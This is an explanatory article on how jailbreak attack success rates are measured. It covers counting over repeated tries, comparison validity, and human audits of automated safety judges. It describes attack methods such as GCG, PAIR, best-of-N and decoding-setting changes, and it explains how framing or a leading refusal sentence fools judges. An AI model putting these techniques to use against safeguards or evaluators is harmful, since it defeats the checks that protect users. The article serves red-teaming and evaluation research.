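# What a jailbreak success rate measures and how fast it goes out of date

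## What an attack success rate is and how one is produced

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out answers that the system would normally refuse to give. MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker puts the attack in the prompt itself rather than hiding it in a web page or document that the model will read later.

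An attack success rate is the share of test requests, or in some studies the share of attempts, that a judge counts as successful attacks. Researchers use these rates to rank attacks and compare models. Developers also report them in system cards, the documents that describe a released model's safety tests.

### One request through a test

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides 100 harmful requests, including one for a phishing email that could trick people into giving away their login details. A request in this plain form is a base request. Many studies first send the base requests unchanged to see how often the model answers without any attack. In the MLCommons test, eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain prompts and 18.65% of the attacked ones. Maple and colleagues call the difference, about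 7.6 percentage points, the "Resilience Gap".

The tester then applies an attack, which turns the base request into a new prompt. A static attack inserts the request into a fixed prompt or template and sends the same wording to every model. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's answers or defences. For example, a second language model might read each refusal and try another phrasing. The distinction affects how reassuring a low success rate is. Chao and colleagues point out that testing a defended model only with prompts found against an undefended one gives a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

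The new prompt goes to the target, which is a model together with its safeguards. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides these safeguards into defences inside the model, chiefly its trained habit of refusing, and defences around it, such as filters on prompts and answers. A model with filters is a different target from the same model without them, and a rate for one can't be used to predict the rate for the other unless someone has tested both. Settings also affect the rate. When Mazeika and colleagues varied only the length of the responses, rates from judges that searched for fixed phrases changed by up to 30%.

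Testers can also easily be wrong about which model they are testing. A company that hosts a model can retrain or replace it under the same product name, and users may see no sign of the change. Mazeika and colleagues warn that closed models "can change under the hood without warning" and may not be available a year later. They were writing about hosted models used as judges, but the same is true of targets. A repeatable test therefore needs a snapshot, which is a fixed, identifiable version of a model. For example, Chao and colleagues list GPT-4-0125-Preview among their targets rather than just GPT-4.

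Conversely, one model can appear under two names. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude from their test any model that had helped write their attacks. After the test, they discovered that one of the tested models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, was a compressed copy of a model that had generated prompts for one attack. In future, they plan to match models by checkpoint (the saved set of weights) rather than by the name a host uses.

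The target's response then goes to a judge, which can be a person, a list of phrases, a classifier (a model trained to label text) or a general language model with written instructions. The judge should apply a success criterion, a definition of a harmful response, but this criterion differs between studies. Maple and colleagues found that, depending on the paper, success may mean that the model does not explicitly refuse, that it makes a substantive attempt, or that its response fulfils the harmful aim. They give this variation as one reason why they sometimes failed to reproduce the success rates reported in the original attack papers.

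Suppose the target answers the phishing request with a draft too vague and clumsy to fool anyone. A judge that looks only for refusals would count this as a success. HarmBench would too, because it accepts a clear attempt even if the result doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure the safeguards separately from the model's skill. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scores how specific and convincing the answer is, and would give the draft a low score.

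### Counting

For a test of n requests with one response each, let J be 1 when the judge counts the response as a success and 0 when it does not. Then

attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

In a hypothetical test with 20 base requests, the tester applies one attack to each and collects 20 responses. The judge flags 8 of them, so the attack success rate is 8/20, or 40%.

Suppose the tester now sends each of the 20 attacked requests three times, and the judge flags 24 of the 60 responses, spread over 13 requests. As a share of attempts, the success rate is still 40%. Many studies, however, count a request as broken if the judge flags at least one of its K responses. This is success within K attempts, which here is 13/20, or 65%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives both measures as forms of attack success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues,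 2026) uses the second and specifies that it is a fraction of requests, not of individual responses.

The judge can also be mistaken. Go back to the 20 single responses and suppose that an expert reads all of them. Of the 8 that the judge flagged, she finds 5 really harmful and 3 harmless. Among the other 12 she finds one harmful response that the judge missed. So 6 of the 20 are really harmful, and the true rate is 30% where the judge reported 40%. Three figures describe how the judge did:

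| Figure | Definition | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (recall) | Share of really harmful responses that the judge flags | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags | 3 of 14, or 21% |
| Precision | Share of flagged responses that are really harmful | 5 of 8, or 63% |

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) includes the false-positive rate among its measures because false positives inflate the measured attack success rate. They inflate it most when real successes are rare, since nearly every response could then be wrongly counted as a success.

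### From refusal phrases to shared benchmarks

Early automated work used the crudest judge, phrase matching. In 2023 Zou and colleagues, who had built a widely used automated attack, counted a response as a success if it contained none of the stock phrases on a list. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) adopts the method and prints its list, which includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "illegal" and about two dozen others. Research groups also chose their own requests and settings, and Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Three shared benchmarks appeared in 2024. HarmBench supplied 510 harmful behaviours and, for most of them, a judge made by further training the open model Llama 2. StrongREJECT supplied 313 requests and a graded score, produced by either a large model following a written rubric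 or a small model trained for the purpose. JailbreakBench compared six judges on 300 examples labelled by human experts and chose Llama-3-70B with written instructions and no special training. That judge agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for phrase matching.

### When two rates can be compared

Shared benchmarks hold the requests, the settings and the judge constant. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is not enough. Drawing on statistics, they treat the observed attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, called the estimand. Here the estimand is the probability that an attack on a given target succeeds.

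Four choices define that quantity: the success criterion, as an ideal judge would apply it; the distribution of requests, meaning which harmful requests are of interest and in what proportions; the attacker's knowledge, access, resources and constraints; and the rule for combining several attempts into one verdict per request. Because the combining rules differ, the 40% and the 65% in the invented test estimate different quantities even though the model, the attack and the judge are the same. A tester never observes the ideal criterion or the full distribution, and instead uses an actual judge to approximate the criterion and a list of test requests to approximate the distribution.

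Chouldechova and colleagues explain the consequence with the example of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. These figures are indisputable as a description of those patients. Calling the treatment superior also assumes that the result carries over to other patients and that three-year survival is a fair test of superiority, when side effects or cost might also count. If the figure for the new treatment were instead for two-year survival, and the figure for standard care were still for three-year survival, the comparison would be invalid. Enrolling thousands more patients would not fix it, because a larger sample would only make the two figures more precise, and they would still measure different things.

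They conclude from this that attack success rates can be compared only if their estimands are comparable (which they call conceptual coherence) and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand.

Coherence can also fail in ways that are harder to spot than a different number of tries. Papers often report that a model is weaker on one type of harm than on another, such as adult content and hate speech, when nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the two lists of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in the other. The comparison would be sound if both lists reflected the harmful requests that real users send to a deployed system. It would then show how often the system complies with each type in ordinary use, which is a narrower claim than that its safeguards are weaker against one of them.

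A success rate can be invalid because some of the requests don't clearly break the policy they are meant to test. A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's usage policy restricts. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy. They found that complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly permitted. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence that the models' safeguards failed.

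It can also fail through the judge. With one response per request, the rate that a tester should expect to observe is

expected rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

In the invented test this gives 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, as it should. The formula also implies that a judge's errors can make one model look safer than another when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected rate is 60% for the model on which the judge's errors lean towards false alarms, and 46% for the one on which they lean towards misses. Using the same judge for both models does not prevent this difference, and neither does equal overall accuracy.

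The framework is persuasive about what can go wrong, and its demand that testers say what they are estimating seems right. In practice, its least settled part is the distribution of requests. A medical researcher can point to a population of patients, whereas benchmark developers usually write or select the requests themselves. For the MLCommons test, Maple and colleagues began with about 12,000 prompts and ran them on 12 models. They kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two models, favoured the ones that most models had handled safely, and had reviewers choose 24 for each of 11 types of harm. This is a sensible way to find requests on which an attack could turn safe responses into unsafe ones. But both the 11.08% and the 18.65% describe this filtered set, and a different filter would probably have produced different figures for the same models.

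None of this applies when a tester only wants an example. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, often serves as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof." One harmful response shows that the safeguards can fail, and it may reveal a kind of failure nobody thought to look for. A developer can begin repairs without knowing whether the method works on 2% of requests or 60%. But Nguyen and colleagues observe that a single success does not establish how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes.

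## Comparing an attack given 392 tries with one given a single try

In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that they could often get harmful answers from open-weight models by changing the decoding settings, without rewording the request. These settings control how a model picks each next word. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes the choice more random. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 89% for this method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the automated attack by Zou and colleagues. They concluded that their method was more effective.

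Chouldechova and colleagues counted the responses using the description of the experiment. Huang's team took 8 samples at each of 49 settings, which makes 392 responses to every request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a classifier judged only that one. GCG instead revises a string of characters added to the request over 500 steps, and the testers collected one response per request after the last step. The same classifier judged both methods, so it was not the obvious difference between them.

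Judging only the response the scorer ranks highest is a stricter test than judging all 392. Chouldechova and colleagues tried both and found that using the scorer lowered the success rate only modestly. The 89% is therefore close to the rate of success within 392 attempts, whereas the 31% is the rate for a single attempt. This published comparison has the same problem as their clinical-trial example, which compares two-year survival with three-year survival.

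### How a 1% chance becomes 98%

Suppose that a request has a chance p of drawing a harmful answer on any one try. The chance that a try fails is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that all K of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, and so

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
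| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 will almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer in 392 tries. More tries raise the success rate without making the attack any better. Huang's method could therefore reach 89% even if it seldom works on any given try, and we can't infer from GCG's 31% how often GCG would succeed with 392 tries.

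Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. GCG produces a series of candidate strings before its final one, and a tester could judge the responses to 392 of them. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on four other open-weight models in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They kept the intermediate prompts from several attacks, including GCG, and sampled many responses instead of one. Success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computing. GCG's 31% on Llama 2 13B would probably also have risen a good deal with 392 tries, though this result can't show by how much.

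The formula assumes independent tries and a constant p, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that it may not describe adaptive attacks, which are meant to raise p from one try to the next. Repeated tries can also add less than the formula predicts. If a tester sets the temperature to zero and keeps sending one prompt, the model returns nearly the same answer every time, so 392 tries are little more likely to succeed than one. As a quick check, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of tries. A result near 0 shows that most tries produced repeated responses, though a result near 1 doesn't prove independence.

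### When every request counts as broken

As K grows, the formula approaches 1 for any p above zero, so given enough tries, every request with any chance of success counts as broken. In the table, the requests with chances of 1% and 10% differ tenfold on one try but by only about two percentage points on 392. Success rates for whole attacks or models converge in the same way. This is a ceiling effect, in which the rates are too close to 100% to show a difference.

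Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, gave three attacks 1,000 tries at each of 159 HarmBench requests. Against Llama 3.1 8B, with HarmBench's own judge, the attacks scored 97.6%, 98.7% and 100%, which are too close to 100% to rank the attacks usefully. The same number of tries did separate the attacks against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where they scored 92.6%, almost 100% and 75.2%, listed in the same order.

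The ceiling also hides differences between models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If ten tries are allowed, both models have a 100% attack success rate.

### One average, two very different models

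How fast a rate climbs towards the ceiling depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If every request in a test has a 10% chance of success per try, the one-try rate is 10% and the rate within 50 tries is about 99.5%. If instead a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 10%, because retrying adds nothing. The one-try rate therefore can't show how much a persistent attacker would gain by retrying.

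Something like this shift from the second case towards the first appears in real models. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang's experiment with the same 100 requests, collecting 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings. They also added two temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0, higher than any in the original. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-try rate stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting and moved noticeably only at the highest temperatures, but the rate within 49 tries climbed as the settings became more random.

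The results for individual requests explain the divergence. At higher temperatures, the chance of success on each try fell for many requests and rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but over 49 tries even a small chance often produces at least one success.

Huang and colleagues claimed that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable. For the 13B model, the replication suggests that this is mostly true when attackers can try many times. But the one-try success rate for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat rose more clearly with temperature, so more random settings may weaken that model's refusals even when an attacker has only one try.

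### Sending the plain request again

If retrying has such a large effect, a new attack ought to beat plain retrying before anyone credits its design. Chouldechova and colleagues made this comparison using the 160 requests from a 2024 study by Chu and colleagues, which tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and allowed about 50 tries per request. As a baseline, Chu's team had sent each request once without a jailbreak, which gave a success rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study.

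Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to the same model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and the success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in Chu's study had reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

The scores of 0.83 and 0.88 should be compared with some caution because the two teams used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect those judges to agree on most responses. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high (the default in Ollama, a program for running open models, is 0.8), and attackers can choose it only where they control the settings. False positives also accumulate over many samples, because a single wrong verdict is enough to mark a request as broken. The original baseline is flawed regardless of these problems, because comparing 50 tries with the attack to one try without it mixes the effect of the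 attack with the effect of retrying.

### Eleven attacks on the same budget

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 black-box attacks, which use only the target model's answers and not its internal workings. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. Every attack had the same limit of 100 calls to the target per request and stopped at its first success. Every response counted as a call, including refusals and any answers that an attack collected while warming up.

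The table shows success rates for four of the attacks on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, averaged over the five targets. Best-of-N randomly changes the prompt's text and tries again. The other three use a second language model to write or revise prompts.

| Calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
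| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

TAP beats best-of-N when few calls are allowed, ties with it at 30 and loses to it at 100. Among the eight attacks that He and colleagues ranked at each budget, PAIR came last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Nguyen and colleagues also found that two attacks swapped places when they changed the number and arrangement of tries. ReNeLLM, however, ranked first at every budget.

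Some of these reversals have stronger evidence than others. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 HarmBench requests, TAP led best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, and best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. TAP's early lead was 34 requests, while best-of-N's later lead was only 9, when both were close to 100%. He and colleagues resampled the HarmBench requests 2,000 times for two of the targets to see how much the curves depended on which requests were included. The curves kept their general shapes, but the uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped at individual budgets. The resampling also doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the attacks were run again.

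Some simple methods also looked better when budgets were equal. One fixed template succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B with a single call, while PAIR and best-of-N each needed more than ten calls to match that rate. The full set of eight templates from the same source averaged 90.7% over the five targets on HarmBench, compared with 70.3% for TAP, which used up to 100 calls and a second model.

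### Attackers do retry

Giving an attack many tries can be as legitimate a test as giving it one. Feng and colleagues argue that one-try tests understate the danger, because a real attacker can automate thousands of attempts and needs only one to work. This seems right for anyone who has cheap access and can recognise a useful answer among the failures. The rate of success within K attempts describes that attacker's chances, as long as the tester states K.

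A developer who accepts this argument has to estimate rates for budgets too large to test. One way is to try each request 100 times and put its success frequency into the formula. Feng and colleagues found that estimates made this way for 1,000 tries were off by 12 percentage points on average, and were generally too low. Most of the error comes from requests with a very small chance of success on each try. If a request succeeds once in 500 tries on average, 100 tries will usually produce no successes, so its estimated success rate will be zero even though it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

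Feng and colleagues instead fit a curve, called a Beta distribution, to the spread of chances over all the requests. For large K this gives

share of requests still unbroken after K tries ≈ C × K^(−α)

where C and α come from the fitted curve. A small α means that many requests have chances near zero, so the unbroken share shrinks slowly. If α is 0.4, for instance, each doubling of the tries breaks about a quarter of the requests that are left. From 100 tries per request, the best version of this method predicted the rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 points.

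*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the overall success rate rises so much more slowly with repeated tries than the formula for a single request implies. The attack succeeds on easy requests early. After that, nearly all further progress comes from the few requests with a tiny chance of success on each try, so these determine the shape of the curve.

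Someone who passes a jailbreak prompt on to others wants it to work every time they use it. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) therefore counts a prompt as successful only if all K evaluations come back harmful, whereas the usual rule requires only one. If each evaluation independently comes back harmful with probability p, the chance that all K do is p^K. A prompt that works 90% of the time passes ten evaluations in a row only 35% of the time, but is practically certain to succeed at least once in ten. In the paper's experiments, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared at a judge temperature of zero, so these figures mainly reflect inconsistency in the judge's verdicts.

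### Equal calls, unequal costs

Setting the same limit on calls to the target model for every attack would have prevented the mismatch in Huang's comparison. He et al. chose calls as their measure because every black-box attack has to make them and outsiders can count them even for a closed model. Providers also restrict calls by setting rate limits and suspending accounts that keep sending abusive prompts. But an attack can make fewer calls to the target by relying more on a second model. To succeed on 60% of JailbreakBench's requests against Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target per request and PAIR needed up to 13. But ReNeLLM called its second model about 17 times per request on average, and PAIR about 7 times. He et al. acknowledge that their measure also leaves out the length of the prompts and answers, the price of access and the human work of writing templates.

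Ehghaghi and colleagues count computing operations instead. They ran three attacks on the base version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, before any safety training. All three broke every request within ten steps. Breaking half of the requests took from about 9 trillion operations per request for a set of templates to 59 trillion for GCG, which tests 128 candidate strings on the model at every step. But outsiders can't count operations exactly for closed models, and a larger model can appear harder to break simply because it needs more operations for every answer.

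Which method had the advantage in Huang's comparison depends on whether we count responses or computing. Huang's method got 392 responses, while GCG got one. But Beyer and colleagues calculate that, at its default settings, GCG uses less than 0.01% of its computing on that single response. By that estimate, a GCG run uses more than 25 times as much computing as 392 responses of the same length.

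## Human reviewers check the automated judges

With 392 tries per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses could count nearly every request as a successful jailbreak, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

To measure how reliable the judges are, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people label 6,642 model responses. The team had taken 100 requests from HarmBench and run five attacks on four open-weight models, which ranged from about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, best-of-N, a variant of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, and the plain request sent repeatedly. Reviewers rated each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The team supplied 2,370 of the labels, and outside labellers who had passed a short quiz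 supplied the rest. When the team rechecked 90 of the outside labels, it agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

The team then compared these labels with the verdicts of four automated judges: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard and JailJudge.

### Why a validated judge can fail in a real test

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of responses. Schwinn and colleagues argue that the responses in a jailbreak test differ from such a set in three ways, which they call shifts.

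Attack shift occurs when an attack distorts the target's answers, for instance into rambling or garbled text that the judge has rarely seen. Model shift arises because each model has its own way of answering and refusing. Chouldechova and colleagues point to Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive safe response that two judges often mistook for a harmful one. The judges seldom made this mistake with other models. Data shift comes from changes in the type of request. Subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

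To measure the combined effect, Schwinn's team selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and attack. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.

A judge that gives scores might do better with a different cut-off between harmless and harmful. The team tested this by measuring how often a judge scores a harmful response higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge did this between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would again give 50%, so moving the cut-off couldn't have made JailJudge reliable.

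These errors also changed the ranking of the attacks. The team multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful. In the example they charted, best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

### A sample made of hard cases

These results need careful reading because a small model trained to give StrongREJECT scores first rated every response, and reviewers saw only those it flagged as harmful. The team filtered the responses this way because Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts, most of which fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget.

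Reviewers rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful and 5,205 (78%) as harmless, so nearly four in five flags were false alarms, at least for this mix of attacks and models. The paper's text swaps the two percentages, but it also reports that the counts fall as the scores rise from 1 to 5, which fits the lower figure for harmful responses.

The near-chance accuracy of the other four judges applies only to responses that another automated judge had already marked as successful jailbreaks, a set with all the easy refusals removed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals that a judge always recognises. If it guesses on the other 100, it will still be right about 95% of the time. A judge can therefore do well in an ordinary validation and badly in the audit. For example, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed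 with the majority of three experts on 92 of 100 responses.

But the success rate is calculated from the flagged responses, so a judge's accuracy on refusals is little reassurance. The audit is good evidence that many flags in such tests are wrong. It is weaker evidence of how often judges are right overall, and it doesn't measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

A demanding definition of harm doesn't explain the false alarms either. Reviewers scored compliance rather than accuracy, so a willing answer counted as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. However, the line between scores of 2 and 3 is blurry, because both cover incomplete answers and the difference is whether the model was steering away from the request or partly complying.

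Best-of-N's fall to last place also depends on when the tester stops. Multiplying by precision treats each broken request as if it had only one flagged response. If 20% of flags are correct, one flag gives a 20% chance that the model produced something harmful, but ten independent flags give an 89% chance that at least one response was harmful. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. With enough of them, best-of-N might regain some of the success rate it lost when multiplied by precision.

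*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a separate study of best-of-N, also indicates how much this attack's results depend on the judge. On the same 12 million responses from a small Qwen model, HarmBench's classifier labeled 0.3% unsafe, while a judge called Granite labeled 4.4% unsafe.

### The same responses, scored from 3% to 53%

Other judges make the opposite mistake and miss most of the harmful responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their classifier. Three people had labeled each response. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the others were small general models prompted to answer yes or no.

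The published precision and recall imply the following success rates for each judge:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier caught nearly all the harmful responses but also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. When the prompted models flagged a response, they were usually right, but the two Qwen models missed more than four-fifths of the harmful responses. Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better wording might have improved their recall.

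Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, suggests why small judges miss so many compliant responses. Eight judges sorted the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they called compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, and the three lowest figures came from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. These three judges mostly labeled compliant responses as evasive. Many of the attacks asked for harmful content as fiction or history, and the small judges seem to have reacted to the form instead of the content. Among the other five judges, the highest count of compliant responses was about twice the lowest.

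Overall agreement can hide this problem. On a second set of 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time but never used the compliant label. Most of the responses were refusals, which the two judges could easily agree on. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses a judge put in each class. This takes no extra work, and an empty class would prompt someone to read the responses.

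The wording of a judge's instructions can change the measured success rate even when the judge model stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of the same instructions and had it judge six models' answers to HarmBench's 400 requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and some models in the middle of the ranking changed places. Copyright requests, a quarter of the total, were by far the most sensitive to the wording. Their combined rate moved by almost 40 percentage points, while the rates for cybercrime and for chemical and biological harms moved by about 4. Zhang had no human labels, so could not tell which wording was best.

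### Six evaluators and a scanner

Some judges do much better than those in the audit. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Yujie Mu compared six evaluation methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

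StrongREJECT came second on both sets, with 89.5% and 93.0%, even though most of its flags in the Schwinn audit were wrong. Several differences probably contribute. Mu applied StrongREJECT's written rubric with a 27-billion-parameter model, whereas Schwinn's team used the small trained scorer. Neither of Mu's sets includes best-of-N attacks, and neither was made by selecting responses that an automated judge had flagged. The second set does leave out refusals, and 22% of its responses are harmful, the same share as in the audit, so removing refusals doesn't by itself make good judges perform no better than chance.

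The second set also shows how errors can cancel. Of its 330 responses, 73 were harmful. The published figures imply that JailbreakBench's method flagged 85 responses, including 30 harmless ones, and missed 18 harmful ones. A tester who compared only the success rates, 26% against a true 22%, would overestimate the judge's accuracy. On another model or attack, the two kinds of error might not offset each other.

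Companies also use automated scanners, which send many kinds of attack to a system and report a success rate for each. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared the built-in evaluators of Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, with Grok 4.1 acting as a judge across 25 attack categories. Garak's evaluators mostly look for set words and patterns. The evaluators and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

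The team then used GPT-5.2 as a reference. In those 22 categories, Grok matched it on 89% of responses and Garak's evaluators on 72%, although Garak's came closer in four of the categories. The paper's headline figure, that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, is a worst case. The paper treats Grok's disagreement rate with GPT-5.2 as a margin of error, but a success rate would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way. GPT-5.2 is also an AI model, and it matched a human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 responses.

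### Attacks that exploit the judge

An attack can raise its success rate by finding responses that the judge gets wrong. Best-of-N can do this by producing so many candidates that the judge wrongly scores some as harmful. The GCG variant in the audit might do it more directly, because it searches for prompts whose answers the judge scores as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues call both judge hacking, though they stress that nobody designed the attacks for that purpose.

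They looked for signs of it by comparing responses from earlier and later in the attacks. Human readers found the later responses no more harmful, which would make sense if the attacks were improving only at fooling judges. But the sample again limits the result, because the initial filter had removed the refusals and other failures that are probably most common early in an attack. The team acknowledges that this is likely why harmfulness was already high at the start.

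Attacks that add meaningless strings of characters may also benefit from judges' mistakes without using the judges' scores. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that these strings are more likely to produce confused answers, which some common judges count as successes. A comparison with an attack written in ordinary language would then favour the meaningless strings.

A judge can also miss harmful text when harmless text surrounds it. Gao took responses that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless framing around the harmful text without changing it. At least one kind of framing reversed the verdict in 57% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 100% for Qwen2.5-3B, though the last figure comes from only 16 responses. Adding just a sentence of refusal at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of these judges' verdicts. A model that opens with a refusal and then answers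 anyway could therefore look much safer than it is.

HarmBench's classifier changed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases, but it was far more vulnerable to an attacker with access to its weights. Gao used GCG against the classifier itself and reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Two people read 80 of the study's responses whose verdicts had been reversed to check that they were still harmful. After settling five disagreements, the team counted all 80 as harmful. In two of those five cases, the refusal at the start of the response had also misled a human reader.

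### From the observed rate to the true one

A tester who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the success rate with simple algebra. The correction starts from the earlier formula, in which the expected rate is the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) times the true rate, plus its false-positive rate (FPR) times the share of harmless responses.

For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, this gives:

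| True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Expected rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 33% | 30.0% | 3.3% | 33.3% | 90% |
| 60% | 54.0% | 2.0% | 56.0% | 96% |

The judge more than triples a true success rate of 2% but slightly understates one of 60%, so it makes a strong defence look worse than it is and a weak one look a little better.

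Rearranging the equation gives the correction:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

An observed success rate of 6.7% becomes (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the error rates and the observed rate.

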